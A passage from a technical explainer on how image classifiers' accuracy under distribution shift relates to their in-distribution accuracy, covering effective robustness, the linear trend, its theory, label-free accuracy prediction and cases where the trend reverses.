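| 80% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 72.2% | 7.8 points |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.90 | 81.5% | 8.5 points |
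| 95% | 1.64 | 1.15 | 87.5% | 7.5 points |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.63 | 94.8% | 4.2 points |

When a model's accuracy on familiar data rises from 90% to 95%, its accuracy on new data rises by 6 points, so the gap narrows. The model has only moved along the same line relating the two accuracies, so the narrower gap doesn't show that it has become more robust. But the ratio of errors on new data to errors on familiar data grows, from about 1.9 for a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data to about five for one with 99%.

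### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues turned the trend into a measure of robustness. They give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly better on the new data but loses nearly three times as much. To compare such models fairly, one needs to know how much a model of each accuracy would normally lose. Let β(*x*) be the OOD accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with ID accuracy *x*. The effective robustness of a model *f* is

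$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))$$

With the slope of 0.7, the trend predicts that a model scoring 90% on familiar data will score 81.5% on new data. If the model scores 85% on new data, its effective robustness is about 3.5 points. A model that scores 95% on familiar data and 87.5% on new data is more accurate on both, but its effective robustness is zero because the trend predicts 87.5%.

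A model can also gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) describes a classifier that sometimes ignores the image and guesses. Suppose the model with 95% accuracy on familiar data and 87.5% on new data has two classes and guesses half of the time. Its accuracies fall to 72.5% and 68.8%. The trend predicts only 66.2% on new data for a model with 72.5% on familiar data, so guessing has added about 2.5 points of effective robustness.

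Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a method causes. If *f′* is the model with the method and *f* the same model without it,

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f') - \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)$$

For the guessing model, τ is about −19 points. A useful method has to make both numbers positive.

A network can have positive effective robustness and still be less accurate on new data than a standard network. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 only on stylised images, and Taori and colleagues measured its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 as 1.4 points. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was about 16 points below that of a standard ResNet-50, and the trend implies a deficit of roughly 15 points on ImageNetV2 as well. Geirhos and colleagues trained another network on both stylised and ordinary images, then on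 ordinary ones alone. It matched the standard ResNet-50's accuracy, but its effective robustness was −0.04 points.

### What 204 ImageNet models showed

The 204 models included 78 with ordinary ImageNet training, 86 with a method meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. Taori and colleagues fitted the trend to the ordinary models only, then measured how far the others lay from it. They used the logit, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which stretches the scale in almost the same way as the probit. The 213 test conditions covered seven natural shifts and many synthetic ones, such as noise, blur, simulated fog and adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to fool a network.

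For ordinary models, ImageNet accuracy closely predicted accuracy on new images, with an R² of 1.00 (rounded) on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. Newer architectures were more accurate on the new images, but by no more than their ImageNet accuracy predicted.

Robustness to synthetic shift rarely carried over to natural shift. Across the models outside the ordinary group, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Training ResNeXt-101, a large network, with DeepAugment and AugMix, which distort the training images, raised its average accuracy on corrupted images from 49.7% to 65.6%, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose only from −0.3 to 0.3 points.

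Taori and colleagues got a different result on video frames, where they counted a model as wrong if it failed on any of up to 20 neighbouring frames that looked much the same. Networks with adversarial training had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. However, their relative robustness was usually negative, averaging −8.5 points on the first dataset for versions of ResNet-50. Ordinary networks lost more accuracy when neighbouring frames were counted, but they were usually still more accurate because they started much higher.

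Some training methods did help on particular shifts. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7, and DeepAugment with AugMix reached an effective robustness of 11.2. Renditions differ from photographs partly in their surface detail, which these methods also disturb, so the training may have suited this shift by chance. On one set of video frames, training on JPEG-compressed images raised accuracy by 6.3 points. None of these methods helped consistently across the other natural shifts.

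The relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNet-A bends at ResNet-50's level. Less accurate models scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, and above that level each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. The bend occurs there because ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

### The effect of more data

Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts. On ImageNetV2 the gains were small, and some models trained on far more data gained nothing.

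| Model | Training data | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet photographs in 11,000 classes | 2.1 points |
| ResNeXt-101, four sizes | 1 billion Instagram images | 1.3 to 1.6 points |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images held by Google | 1.1 points |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.2 points |
| BiT, a large ResNet-101 | A larger version of ImageNet | −1.4 points |
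| GoogLeNet | Ordinary ImageNet | 1.0 point |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary ImageNet | −0.8 points |

The last two rows show how far ordinary models scatter around the trend. A gain of 1 or 2 points is not much larger than this variation between architectures, but the four Instagram models agree closely enough that chance is unlikely to explain their gains. The gains were also small compared with the overall drop in accuracy. For EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate model in the study, the extra data reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from an expected 8.6 points to 7.5.

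Two of the models were trained on the same 300 million images but had different results, so the number of images cannot be the whole explanation. EfficientNet-L2 used self-training, in which one network labels images to train the next. The two models also have different architectures, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of training method.

Taori and colleagues tested the effect of quantity alone by training networks on between a half and a thirty-second of the ImageNet photographs. These networks were less accurate on both test sets and stayed on the line. Training on 500, 250 or 125 of the 1,000 classes had no effect on effective robustness either. Random samples of ImageNet contain the same kinds of pictures whatever their size, so the first result fits the idea that variety matters more than quantity. But the experiment only covers datasets smaller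 than ImageNet, and growing well beyond it could have a different effect. Much larger collections of captioned images later produced bigger gains, beginning with CLIP.

### Beyond ImageNet

Older theory gave little reason to expect a linear relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. It typically bounds the difference between the two accuracies by some distance between the distributions. When the shift is large, the bound is loose, so models with the same ID accuracy could have very different OOD accuracies. To test whether real models vary this much, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000, measured each one's ID and OOD accuracy, and fitted a line on the probit scale.

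| Training data | New data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a replication | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test images with simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW, satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
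| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10.2, another replication of CIFAR-10, models stayed on the line under nearly every change in how the researchers trained them. Logistic regression, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same line as deep networks. Changing a network's size, regularisation or optimiser moved it along the line, as did stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the images. R² was 0.99 in each of these comparisons, and the pattern was the same on FMoW and several other shifts.

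The wildlife results are weaker than the rest. Miller and colleagues count iWildCam as a shift with a linear trend, but an R² of 0.536 leaves almost half of the variation unexplained. Many of its species appear fewer than ten times in the test set, which makes the averaged F1 score noisy. Baek and colleagues used the same collection of models and obtained a higher R² of 0.738, but counted iWildCam as a shift where the trend fails.

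Miller and colleagues also tested networks that were pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. On CIFAR-10 and FMoW, these networks were more accurate than models trained from scratch but fell on the same line. On iWildCam, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that ImageNet shows animals and objects from many angles, which helps with unfamiliar wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, since these are all taken from above.

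An ImageNet network can classify CIFAR-10 pictures without training on them, because the categories match classes in ImageNet. Such a network should do equally well on the original CIFAR-10 test set and on a replication, if the two are equally hard. The accuracy of these networks fell less on the replication than that of networks trained on CIFAR-10, but it still fell. Part of the usual drop therefore comes from training on CIFAR-10, and the rest comes from the new pictures being harder for current models.

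### The loss remains

A model's accuracy on new data can be predictable from its accuracy on familiar data and still be much lower. ResNet-152 falls almost exactly on the line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNetV2 accuracy, yet it is 11 points less accurate on ImageNetV2's new photographs, while people score about the same on both sets. If the trend continued unchanged at higher accuracies, a model would need about 91% on ImageNet to do as well on ImageNetV2 as PNASNet did on ImageNet.

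The trend also doesn't show that raising ID accuracy is the best way to improve OOD accuracy. It summarises the models trained so far, nearly all by ordinary training or something close to it, and a new method could in principle produce models far above it. When they wrote *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues described models that beat the trend as "exceptionally rare".

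Where the trend holds, someone choosing between two models for use on new data can take the one with the higher ID accuracy. But it is hard to know in advance whether the trend will hold.

### A change of hospital

Camelyon17, the set of tumour slides, was the clearest exception that Miller and colleagues found. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at a new one. Since tumour and normal patches are equally common, 50% is no better than guessing. Accuracy at the familiar hospitals therefore did not predict which of these models would work at the new one.

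The spread remained when the researchers averaged each model's results over ten training runs, so random variation between runs isn't the main cause. Pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten the relationship. Strong data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, reduced the spread considerably but did not eliminate it.

Another possible cause is that the test patches are less varied than their number suggests. All 85,054 come from ten slides at one hospital, so a model that handles one slide's staining badly may misclassify thousands of patches. Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR-10 by building sets from a few images and many altered copies of each. This increased the variation in OOD accuracy much more when done to the test set than to the training set. Some of the spread on Camelyon17 may therefore reflect the small number of test slides.

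### A theorem for Gaussian data

Miller and colleagues also proved that a line must appear in a simple case. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the input *x* be a list of *d* numbers from a normal distribution centred on *y*μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θᵀ*x*. For examples with *y* = +1, this score has mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, and the classifier is right whenever the score is positive. Its accuracy is therefore

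$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

The probit of the accuracy is the ratio in the brackets, the strength of the signal divided by the noise.

The shift changes this ratio in a simple way. It multiplies the class centre μ by α and the noise by γ, and it moves the centre a distance β in a random direction Δ. On the shifted data,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

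The first term is a line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The last term differs between classifiers, but a random direction in a space of many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the term is tiny. With probability at least 1 − δ, its size is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

For 100,000 dimensions and β/(γσ) = 0.5, that is less than 0.005 with 95% probability. Miller and colleagues simulated the case α = 0.7 and γ = 1, which gives the slope in the earlier table. In the simulation, nearest-neighbour classifiers also followed this line, although the theorem does not cover them.

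The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. An attacker who looks at the classifier before choosing the shift violates this condition, which is why adversarial attacks do not produce a line. Pretraining can also violate it if the extra data contain information about the shift, and the classifier can then be more accurate on the new data than the line predicts.

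Real trends also have an offset, which the theorem's line lacks. Under the theorem, a classifier at 50% stays at 50% on the new data, whereas the ImageNetV2 line has a slope close to 1 and most of its drop comes from the offset. *Monotonic Risk Relations under Distribution Shifts* analyses a broader range of models and shifts. It proves that ID and OOD performance rise and fall together as the amount of training data or the strength of regularisation varies, but different classes of models can follow different curves. The single line that networks and older methods share on CIFAR-10 is thus more regular than this theory requires.

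### Why Gaussian noise breaks the line

The theorem assumes that data vary equally in every direction. Real images vary far more in some directions than in others, because neighbouring pixels tend to change together. As a result, adding equal noise in every direction affects classifiers differently, even if their in-distribution accuracy is the same.

Suppose one classifier uses a strong feature with mean 2.56 and standard deviation 2, and another uses a faint one with mean 0.128 and standard deviation 0.1. Each mean is 1.28 times its standard deviation, so both classifiers are right 90% of the time. Adding independent noise with standard deviation 1 to each feature raises the first standard deviation from 2 to 2.24 and the second from 0.1 to about 1. The first classifier's accuracy falls to 87% and the second's to 55%. If the noise were proportional to each feature's standard deviation,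 both classifiers would lose the same amount of accuracy.

Miller and colleagues tried both kinds of noise on CIFAR-10. R² was 0.44 with equal noise in every direction and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images, meaning the same pattern of variation across pixels. The theory had predicted an improvement, so this is good evidence that it is at least partly right about real images. It doesn't yet explain why the trend held under fog on CIFAR-10 without any such matching, or why corruptions in general gave straighter lines on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

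D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks, which differed much more on pixelated images than on ObjectNet, fit the same division between shifts.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The Gaussian theorem describes the data, while Mania and Sra start from the models, in particular from how often different models fail on the same images.

Suppose three models are right on 60%, 70% and 80% of the old images, and each is right on everything that the weaker ones get right. The second model then gets a further group of images right, and the third gets another group right, each making up 10% of the old data. If these groups make up 8% and 9% of the new data, and the first model scores 48% there, the others score 56% and 65%. When the three models' new scores are plotted against their old ones, the points are almost exactly on a line. They stay close to a line as long as the shift does not make one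 group much more common than the other.

Both conditions are necessary. In one example by Mania and Sra, three models are perfectly ordered in this way, but the shift is large. Inputs that only the second and third models classify correctly grow from 10% to 40% of the data, and inputs that only the third classifies correctly disappear. The models' accuracies change from 60%, 70% and 80% to 50%, 90% and 90%. In another example, the shift is as mild as the one between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the models make their errors independently. Their accuracies become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the middle model falls to last place.

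Real models come close to the ordered case, in which the stronger of two models is right on every image the weaker one gets right. For every pair of the 66 ImageNet models, the weaker model alone was right on less than 9% of images, and for three-quarters of the pairs on less than 5%. If that figure is 5% and the shift is as large as measured, the theory guarantees that three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% lie within 4.2 points of some line. The probit line was within 1 point of every model, so the theory explains why a trend exists but not why it is so exact.

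The model of image difficulty and classifier skill by Recht and colleagues gives an exact line. If a model with skill *s* is right on an image of difficulty *t* with probability Φ(*s* − *t*), and difficulty is normally distributed with mean *D* and standard deviation *v*, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) = \frac{s - D}{\sqrt{1 + v^2}}$$

On the probit scale, accuracy on each test set is a linear function of *s*, so accuracy on one set is also a linear function of accuracy on the other. If the new images are harder on average, *D* is larger and the line has a negative offset, as on ImageNetV2.

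Neither account explains why models find the same images hard. Mania and Sra suggest the training data and the type of model as possible reasons but do not decide between them. The data are the more likely reason, since very different types of model fall on the same line when trained on CIFAR-10, while training on different data can move a model off that line.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

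Checking whether a trend holds normally requires labelled examples from the new source, and with enough of those, accuracy can be measured directly. Baek and colleagues found that they could check without labels by counting how often two networks give the same answer, whether right or wrong. On shifts where accuracy on new data is a linear function of accuracy on familiar data, agreement between pairs of networks is also linear, with almost the same slope and intercept.

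| Shift | Slope: accuracy, agreement | Offset: accuracy, agreement | R²: accuracy, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, 0.972 | −0.309, −0.274 | 0.997, 0.993 |
| FMoW | 0.952, 0.954 | −0.163, −0.121 | 0.998, 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, 0.839 | −0.287, −0.226 | 0.999, 0.996 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.381 | 0.046, 0.075 | 0.263, 0.226 |

Researchers can estimate a network's accuracy on new images without labelling them. They run a group of networks on labelled familiar images and unlabelled new ones, and measure how often the networks agree on each set. They then fit a line relating the two agreement rates on the probit scale, and apply it to the network's accuracy on the familiar images. For ResNet-152, which has 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, the line gives an estimate of 68.7% on ImageNetV2, compared with a measured 67.0%. A refined version also uses each network's own agreement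 with the others. The group can be made up of copies of one network saved at different stages of a single training run, but the errors are somewhat larger.

The refined method was off by an average of 1.3 points for FMoW and 2.1 for ImageNetV2, but by about 5 for Camelyon17 and iWildCam. Baek and colleagues point out that users can spot such cases because the agreement line fits poorly. However, the estimate can also be off when the line fits well. On CIFAR-10.2 the fit was almost perfect, but the slope was too steep and the average error was 3.9 points. The method also works only for neural networks. Random forests and other older classifiers follow the accuracy line, but their agreement line has a different slope and offset, and nobody has fully explained why the two lines match only for neural networks.

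In 2025, *ODP-Bench* tested agreement and nine other prediction methods on 1,444 models. It scored each method by rank correlation, which is 1 if the method puts the models in the right order and −1 if it reverses them. Agreement scored above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, including 0.996 on ImageNetV2 and 0.86 on FMoW. But it scored −0.64 on Camelyon17 and −0.53 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. On those two datasets, the models it rated highest tended to be among the worst, so choosing a model by agreement would have been worse than choosing at random.

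Agreement between networks also scored poorly on the rarest groups in the bird and celebrity datasets, at 0.47 on Waterbirds and 0.16 for hair colour. Small groups alone do not explain this. When the researchers divided PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, by type of object, agreement scored between 0.68 and 0.92 within each type. They conclude that spurious correlations are a key reason for the failures. Agreement cannot detect an error that the networks share. For example, two networks that both rely on the background will agree that a waterbird in a forest is a landbird.

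## When does that prediction fail?

Accuracy on familiar data stops predicting accuracy on new data when models differ mainly in how much they rely on a feature that becomes misleading after the shift. Models that are more accurate on familiar data can then be less accurate on new data, a pattern known as accuracy on the inverse line. Researchers have found it in tumour slides, research abstracts and online comments, and within benchmarks where the two accuracies rise together overall. It remains unclear how common the pattern is in practice.

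### Where the slope changes sign

In the worked example with waterbirds and landbirds, a rule based on the bird is right 90% of the time, and a rule based on the background is right on 95% of the training images. Suppose each model in a collection follows the background on a randomly chosen share *q* of images and the bird on the rest. If the background matches the bird in a share *a* of the new images, then

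$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}} = 0.90 + 0.05\,q, \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}} = 0.90 + (a - 0.90)\,q$$

ID accuracy always rises with *q*. OOD accuracy rises with *q* if *a* is above 90% and falls if *a* is below it. When *a* is 92%, the model that always follows the background loses three points but is still the best choice. When *a* is 85%, it is the worst choice, even though the background still predicts the bird fairly well. The ranking of the models can therefore reverse without the correlation between background and bird reversing.

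Real models also differ in general skill, and greater skill tends to raise both accuracies. If models differ a lot in skill but only a little in how much they use the background, the points will lie close to a rising line even where using the background does harm. If every model uses the background to the same extent, the whole line moves down but stays straight. A good linear fit is therefore not evidence that the models have avoided shortcuts.

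### Retraining one layer on tumour slides

On Camelyon17, the set of tumour slides, models with similar ID accuracy had very different accuracy at a new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that models with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital. They took ten DenseNet-121s, a type of CNN, which the dataset's creators had pretrained with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each, using ten seeds and one to ten passes through the data. This gave them 1,000 models with ordinary training.

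They also wanted models with a wider range of behaviour, so they trained 24 copies of the last layer side by side and penalised the copies for relying on the same features. If *h* is the frozen network's output for an image *x*, and *g*ᵢ is the *i*-th copy, the training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

The gradient of *g*ᵢ points in the direction in which a small change to *h* raises that copy's score fastest. The product of two gradients is large when the two copies respond to the same features, so minimising the sum pushes the copies apart. With λ set to 10, this produced another 24,000 models.

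For nearly all of the ten networks, longer ordinary training raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy, both typically by no more than a couple of percentage points. The diverse models covered a much wider range of accuracies, and for several networks they showed the whole curve, in which OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy up to a point and then falls.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this because their models were too alike. To show this, they kept only the ordinary models trained for all ten passes and plotted the ten networks together. The points formed a vertical line because ID accuracy was nearly the same everywhere while OOD accuracy varied widely. Wenzel and colleagues had seen such lines in a large study and reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The ten networks differ in overall accuracy at the new hospital, and those differences hide the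 smaller decline within each network.

Few people would train a classifier the way the diverse models were trained. But the ordinary models follow the same downward slope, and someone who picked the version with the highest ID accuracy would usually have picked one whose OOD accuracy had already peaked. The trade-off is not inherent in recognising tumours, because methods that build in extra knowledge of the task exceed both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in this experiment.

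### How widespread is the inverse pattern?

Teney and colleagues then examined five more datasets without the diversity penalty. They used ordinary training and several well-known variants that rebalance or blend the training examples, repeated each run with ten seeds, and recorded both accuracies after every pass. They count four of the five as showing an inverse pattern, but its strength varies widely.

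| Dataset | What they compared with ID performance | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts in 172 subject categories | Accuracy in another time period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | Trade-off when training the whole language model, minimal when training only the last layer |
| Yearbook portraits | Accuracy in another time period | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off at the highest accuracies |
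| Hospital readmissions | Performance in another time period | Mostly positive |

A trade-off is expected on Waterbirds because its shortcut was planted. The abstracts are the strongest natural case, though even they may not involve a shortcut. Some of the training variants reweight the categories, so part of the trade-off could come from subjects becoming more or less common over time.

The plots highlight the pass with the highest ID accuracy and the pass with the highest OOD accuracy in each run. By definition, the second of these can't have higher ID accuracy or lower OOD accuracy than the first, so a line between them can't slope upward, even if the differences are pure noise. Therefore, only the full set of points is evidence of a trade-off.

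Teney and colleagues suggest that the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy depends on the size of the shift. The two rise together under mild shifts such as ImageNetV2. Under larger shifts, there is no clear trend, or one falls as the other rises. Under the most severe shifts, every model does badly out of distribution. Teney and colleagues describe this ordering as informal and say it is hard to estimate how often the inverse pattern occurs.

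### Memorising wrong labels

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied data in which a few signal features determine the label and many nuisance features are irrelevant to it. Because the signal features indicate the correct label, a model that fits every training example must put weight on nuisance features to fit the wrong labels. These weights may reduce accuracy only slightly on data like the training data, but a shift that moves many nuisance features in an unfavourable direction can overwhelm the signal.

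They proved this for a linear classifier that predicts the sign of the score ŵ·*x*. The shift adds a random vector δ with mean ν, which leaves the signal features alone and varies independently from one nuisance feature to the next. Let *k* be the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses. The theorem has three conditions on the classifier:

- The weight on each of these *k* features has a size between τ and *M*.
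- The average shift works against the weights, so that −Σŵᵢνᵢ ≥ γΣ|ŵᵢ| for some γ > 0, summing over the *k* features.
- Positive scores on the original data are never higher than some number *C*, and *C* is at most τγ*k*.

Then the shift turns any given positive prediction negative with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

where σ measures the random variation of the shift in each feature. Suppose all the nuisance weights have size 0.1, γ is 0.5, σ is 1 and no score exceeds 2. With 50 nuisance features, the shift flips a positive prediction at least 22% of the time. With 100 it does so at least 98.9% of the time, although no single weight has grown. A corollary relaxes the last condition, so that only some of the examples need low scores, and the guaranteed damage shrinks accordingly.

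The theorem gives conditions for high OOD error. For the trend to reverse, whatever improves ID accuracy must also increase the use of nuisance features. Sanyal and colleagues showed this in a simulation with 300 features, only one of them informative, where 20% of the labels were wrong by default. Larger training sets raised ID accuracy, but they also contained more wrong labels to memorise, so the classifier used more nuisance features and OOD accuracy fell. When the labels were correct, both accuracies rose as the training set grew.

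They found the same reversal in over 400 networks trained on satellite images, using a version of FMoW with a planted link between region and category. Among networks that fitted every training label, the relationship was negative when the training data included wrong labels and positive when it didn't. When training stopped before the networks fitted every label, the relationship stayed positive despite the wrong labels, but was weaker. So in these experiments, a planted correlation alone was not enough to reverse the trend.

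The labels of the satellite images were corrupted with a probability of 0.5, far above any estimate of the share of wrong labels in ImageNet. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, since the tumour classifiers showed an inverse pattern without anyone adding wrong labels.

### A search for images on which better models do worse

A positive trend over a whole test set can hide a negative trend in part of it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives a simple example from text classification, with a planted cue involving actors. An ordinarily trained model was right 87.0% of the time when the cue agreed with the label and 57.4% when the two conflicted. Pooling the test examples averages out most of this difference.

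That comparison is possible only because the researchers knew the cue. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce OODSelect, a method that does not require knowing the cue. They start with hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same familiar data. They measure each model's ID accuracy, run it on every new image and record which images it gets right. They then fix a subset size *S* and search for the *S* images on which ID and OOD accuracy have the lowest correlation across models.

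There are far too many possible subsets to try them all, so the search gives each image *j* a weight *s*ⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\,s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

Both accuracies are on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight near *S*. The search uses 60% of the models, its settings are chosen on another 20%, and the final correlations are computed on the remaining 20%.

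For each dataset, the table lists the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less. The last column is for a subset of the same size, made up of the images that models most often get wrong.

| New data | Size of subset | All images | Subset | Subset, by rank | Most misclassified |
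|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Photographs (VLCS) | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Wildlife camera | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
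| Sketches (PACS) | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

A plot in the same paper gives a correlation of −0.60, rather than −0.46, for the 55,000 X-rays, and 0.86 for the full set of 71,433. This difference matters little, because the correlation is −0.83 at 50,000 X-rays and −0.99 at 30,000. The wildlife result is less certain. On 1,000 of the camera's 6,122 images, the correlation is −0.77, but the rank correlation is only −0.22, with a standard error of 0.18. The rank correlation is positive at hospital 5 and for the sketches, so the inverse pattern there seems to depend on a few unusual models.

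### Could a search always find such images?

An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation might find one in any dataset by fitting chance patterns. Testing on held-out models is the best check against this, because a subset chosen to fit the peculiarities of one group of models shouldn't produce the same pattern in another. But random splits leave similar models, such as a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152, on both sides. When Salaudeen and colleagues kept each model family on one side of the split, the X-ray correlation changed in strength but stayed negative.

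Random subsets of the same sizes all had correlations within 0.02 of the full set's, so small samples do not cause the reversal. Comparing OODSelect's subsets with the most misclassified examples tests whether it merely picks hard ones. It clearly does not for the X-rays, comments and hospital 4, but for the VLCS photographs the two correlations, −0.33 and −0.23, are too close to tell. The 7,500 most misclassified X-rays also have a negative correlation, −0.44, but OODSelect's subset of that size reaches −0.98.

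The controls show that better models share systematic errors on certain images, but not that the shift caused those errors. In the bird example, 5% of the *training* images have a misleading background, and a model's accuracy on these is 0.90(1 − *q*), which falls as its overall ID accuracy rises. A search of ID data would therefore find an inverse subset too.

The size of a subset can also be misleading, because images that every model gets right enlarge it without contributing to the pattern. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 images falls from 60% for the weakest model to 50% for the best, while every model is right on another 9,000. Accuracy on all 10,000 falls from 96% to 95%, and the correlation can still be close to −1. The X-ray result therefore doesn't show that better models do worse on three-quarters of patients.

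Wrong labels in the test set are another possible cause. In a task with two classes, a model that would be right on 90% of correctly labelled images scores 10% on similar images with the labels swapped, and a worse model scores higher. However, general-purpose models that had not been trained on the task showed strong positive correlations on the selected images, from 0.62 for VLCS to 1.00 for the tumour slides. Swapped labels would have lowered the scores of the better general-purpose models too, so these correlations are some evidence that the errors come from the training data. They are not conclusive, because the general-purpose models' training data may have included these public datasets.

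The common features of the selected images are only partly known. Those from the wildlife camera include half-hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded ones tend to show a centred bobcat in daylight. MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged heart or central chest cavity. The make-up of the X-ray subset differs modestly from that of the full set, with one category of pleural findings at 68% rather than 61%. Automatic descriptions of the other subsets were unreliable. For example, one description for VLCS, a set of everyday photographs, was "x-ray or radiographic".

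### Can a benchmark with a rising line test for shortcuts?

A long-standing puzzle in domain generalisation is why algorithms designed for it do not clearly outperform ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ERM did as well as the best of them. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, still found no clear evidence that such algorithms outperform ERM on standard benchmarks.

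In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) blame the datasets. If using a spurious feature still helps on the test data, an algorithm that removes it will score worse than ERM. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold, so a benchmark with a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy does not meet them.

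A workshop paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, puts the requirement in words. The spurious correlation must reverse in the new data, or its signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough. A simple case shows how far that is. Let a core and a spurious feature each have mean +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. The best ID classifier adds the two. If the spurious feature's mean becomes *m* and its noise *v* in the new data, this classifier has accuracy

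$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1 + m}{\sqrt{1 + v^2}}\right)$$

A classifier that uses only the core feature has accuracy Φ(1), or 84.1%, everywhere.

| Spurious feature in the new data | Both features | Core feature only |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Half as strong | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| A quarter as strong | 81.2% | 84.1% |
| As strong, with twice the noise | 81.4% | 84.1% |
| Reversed | 50.0% | 84.1% |

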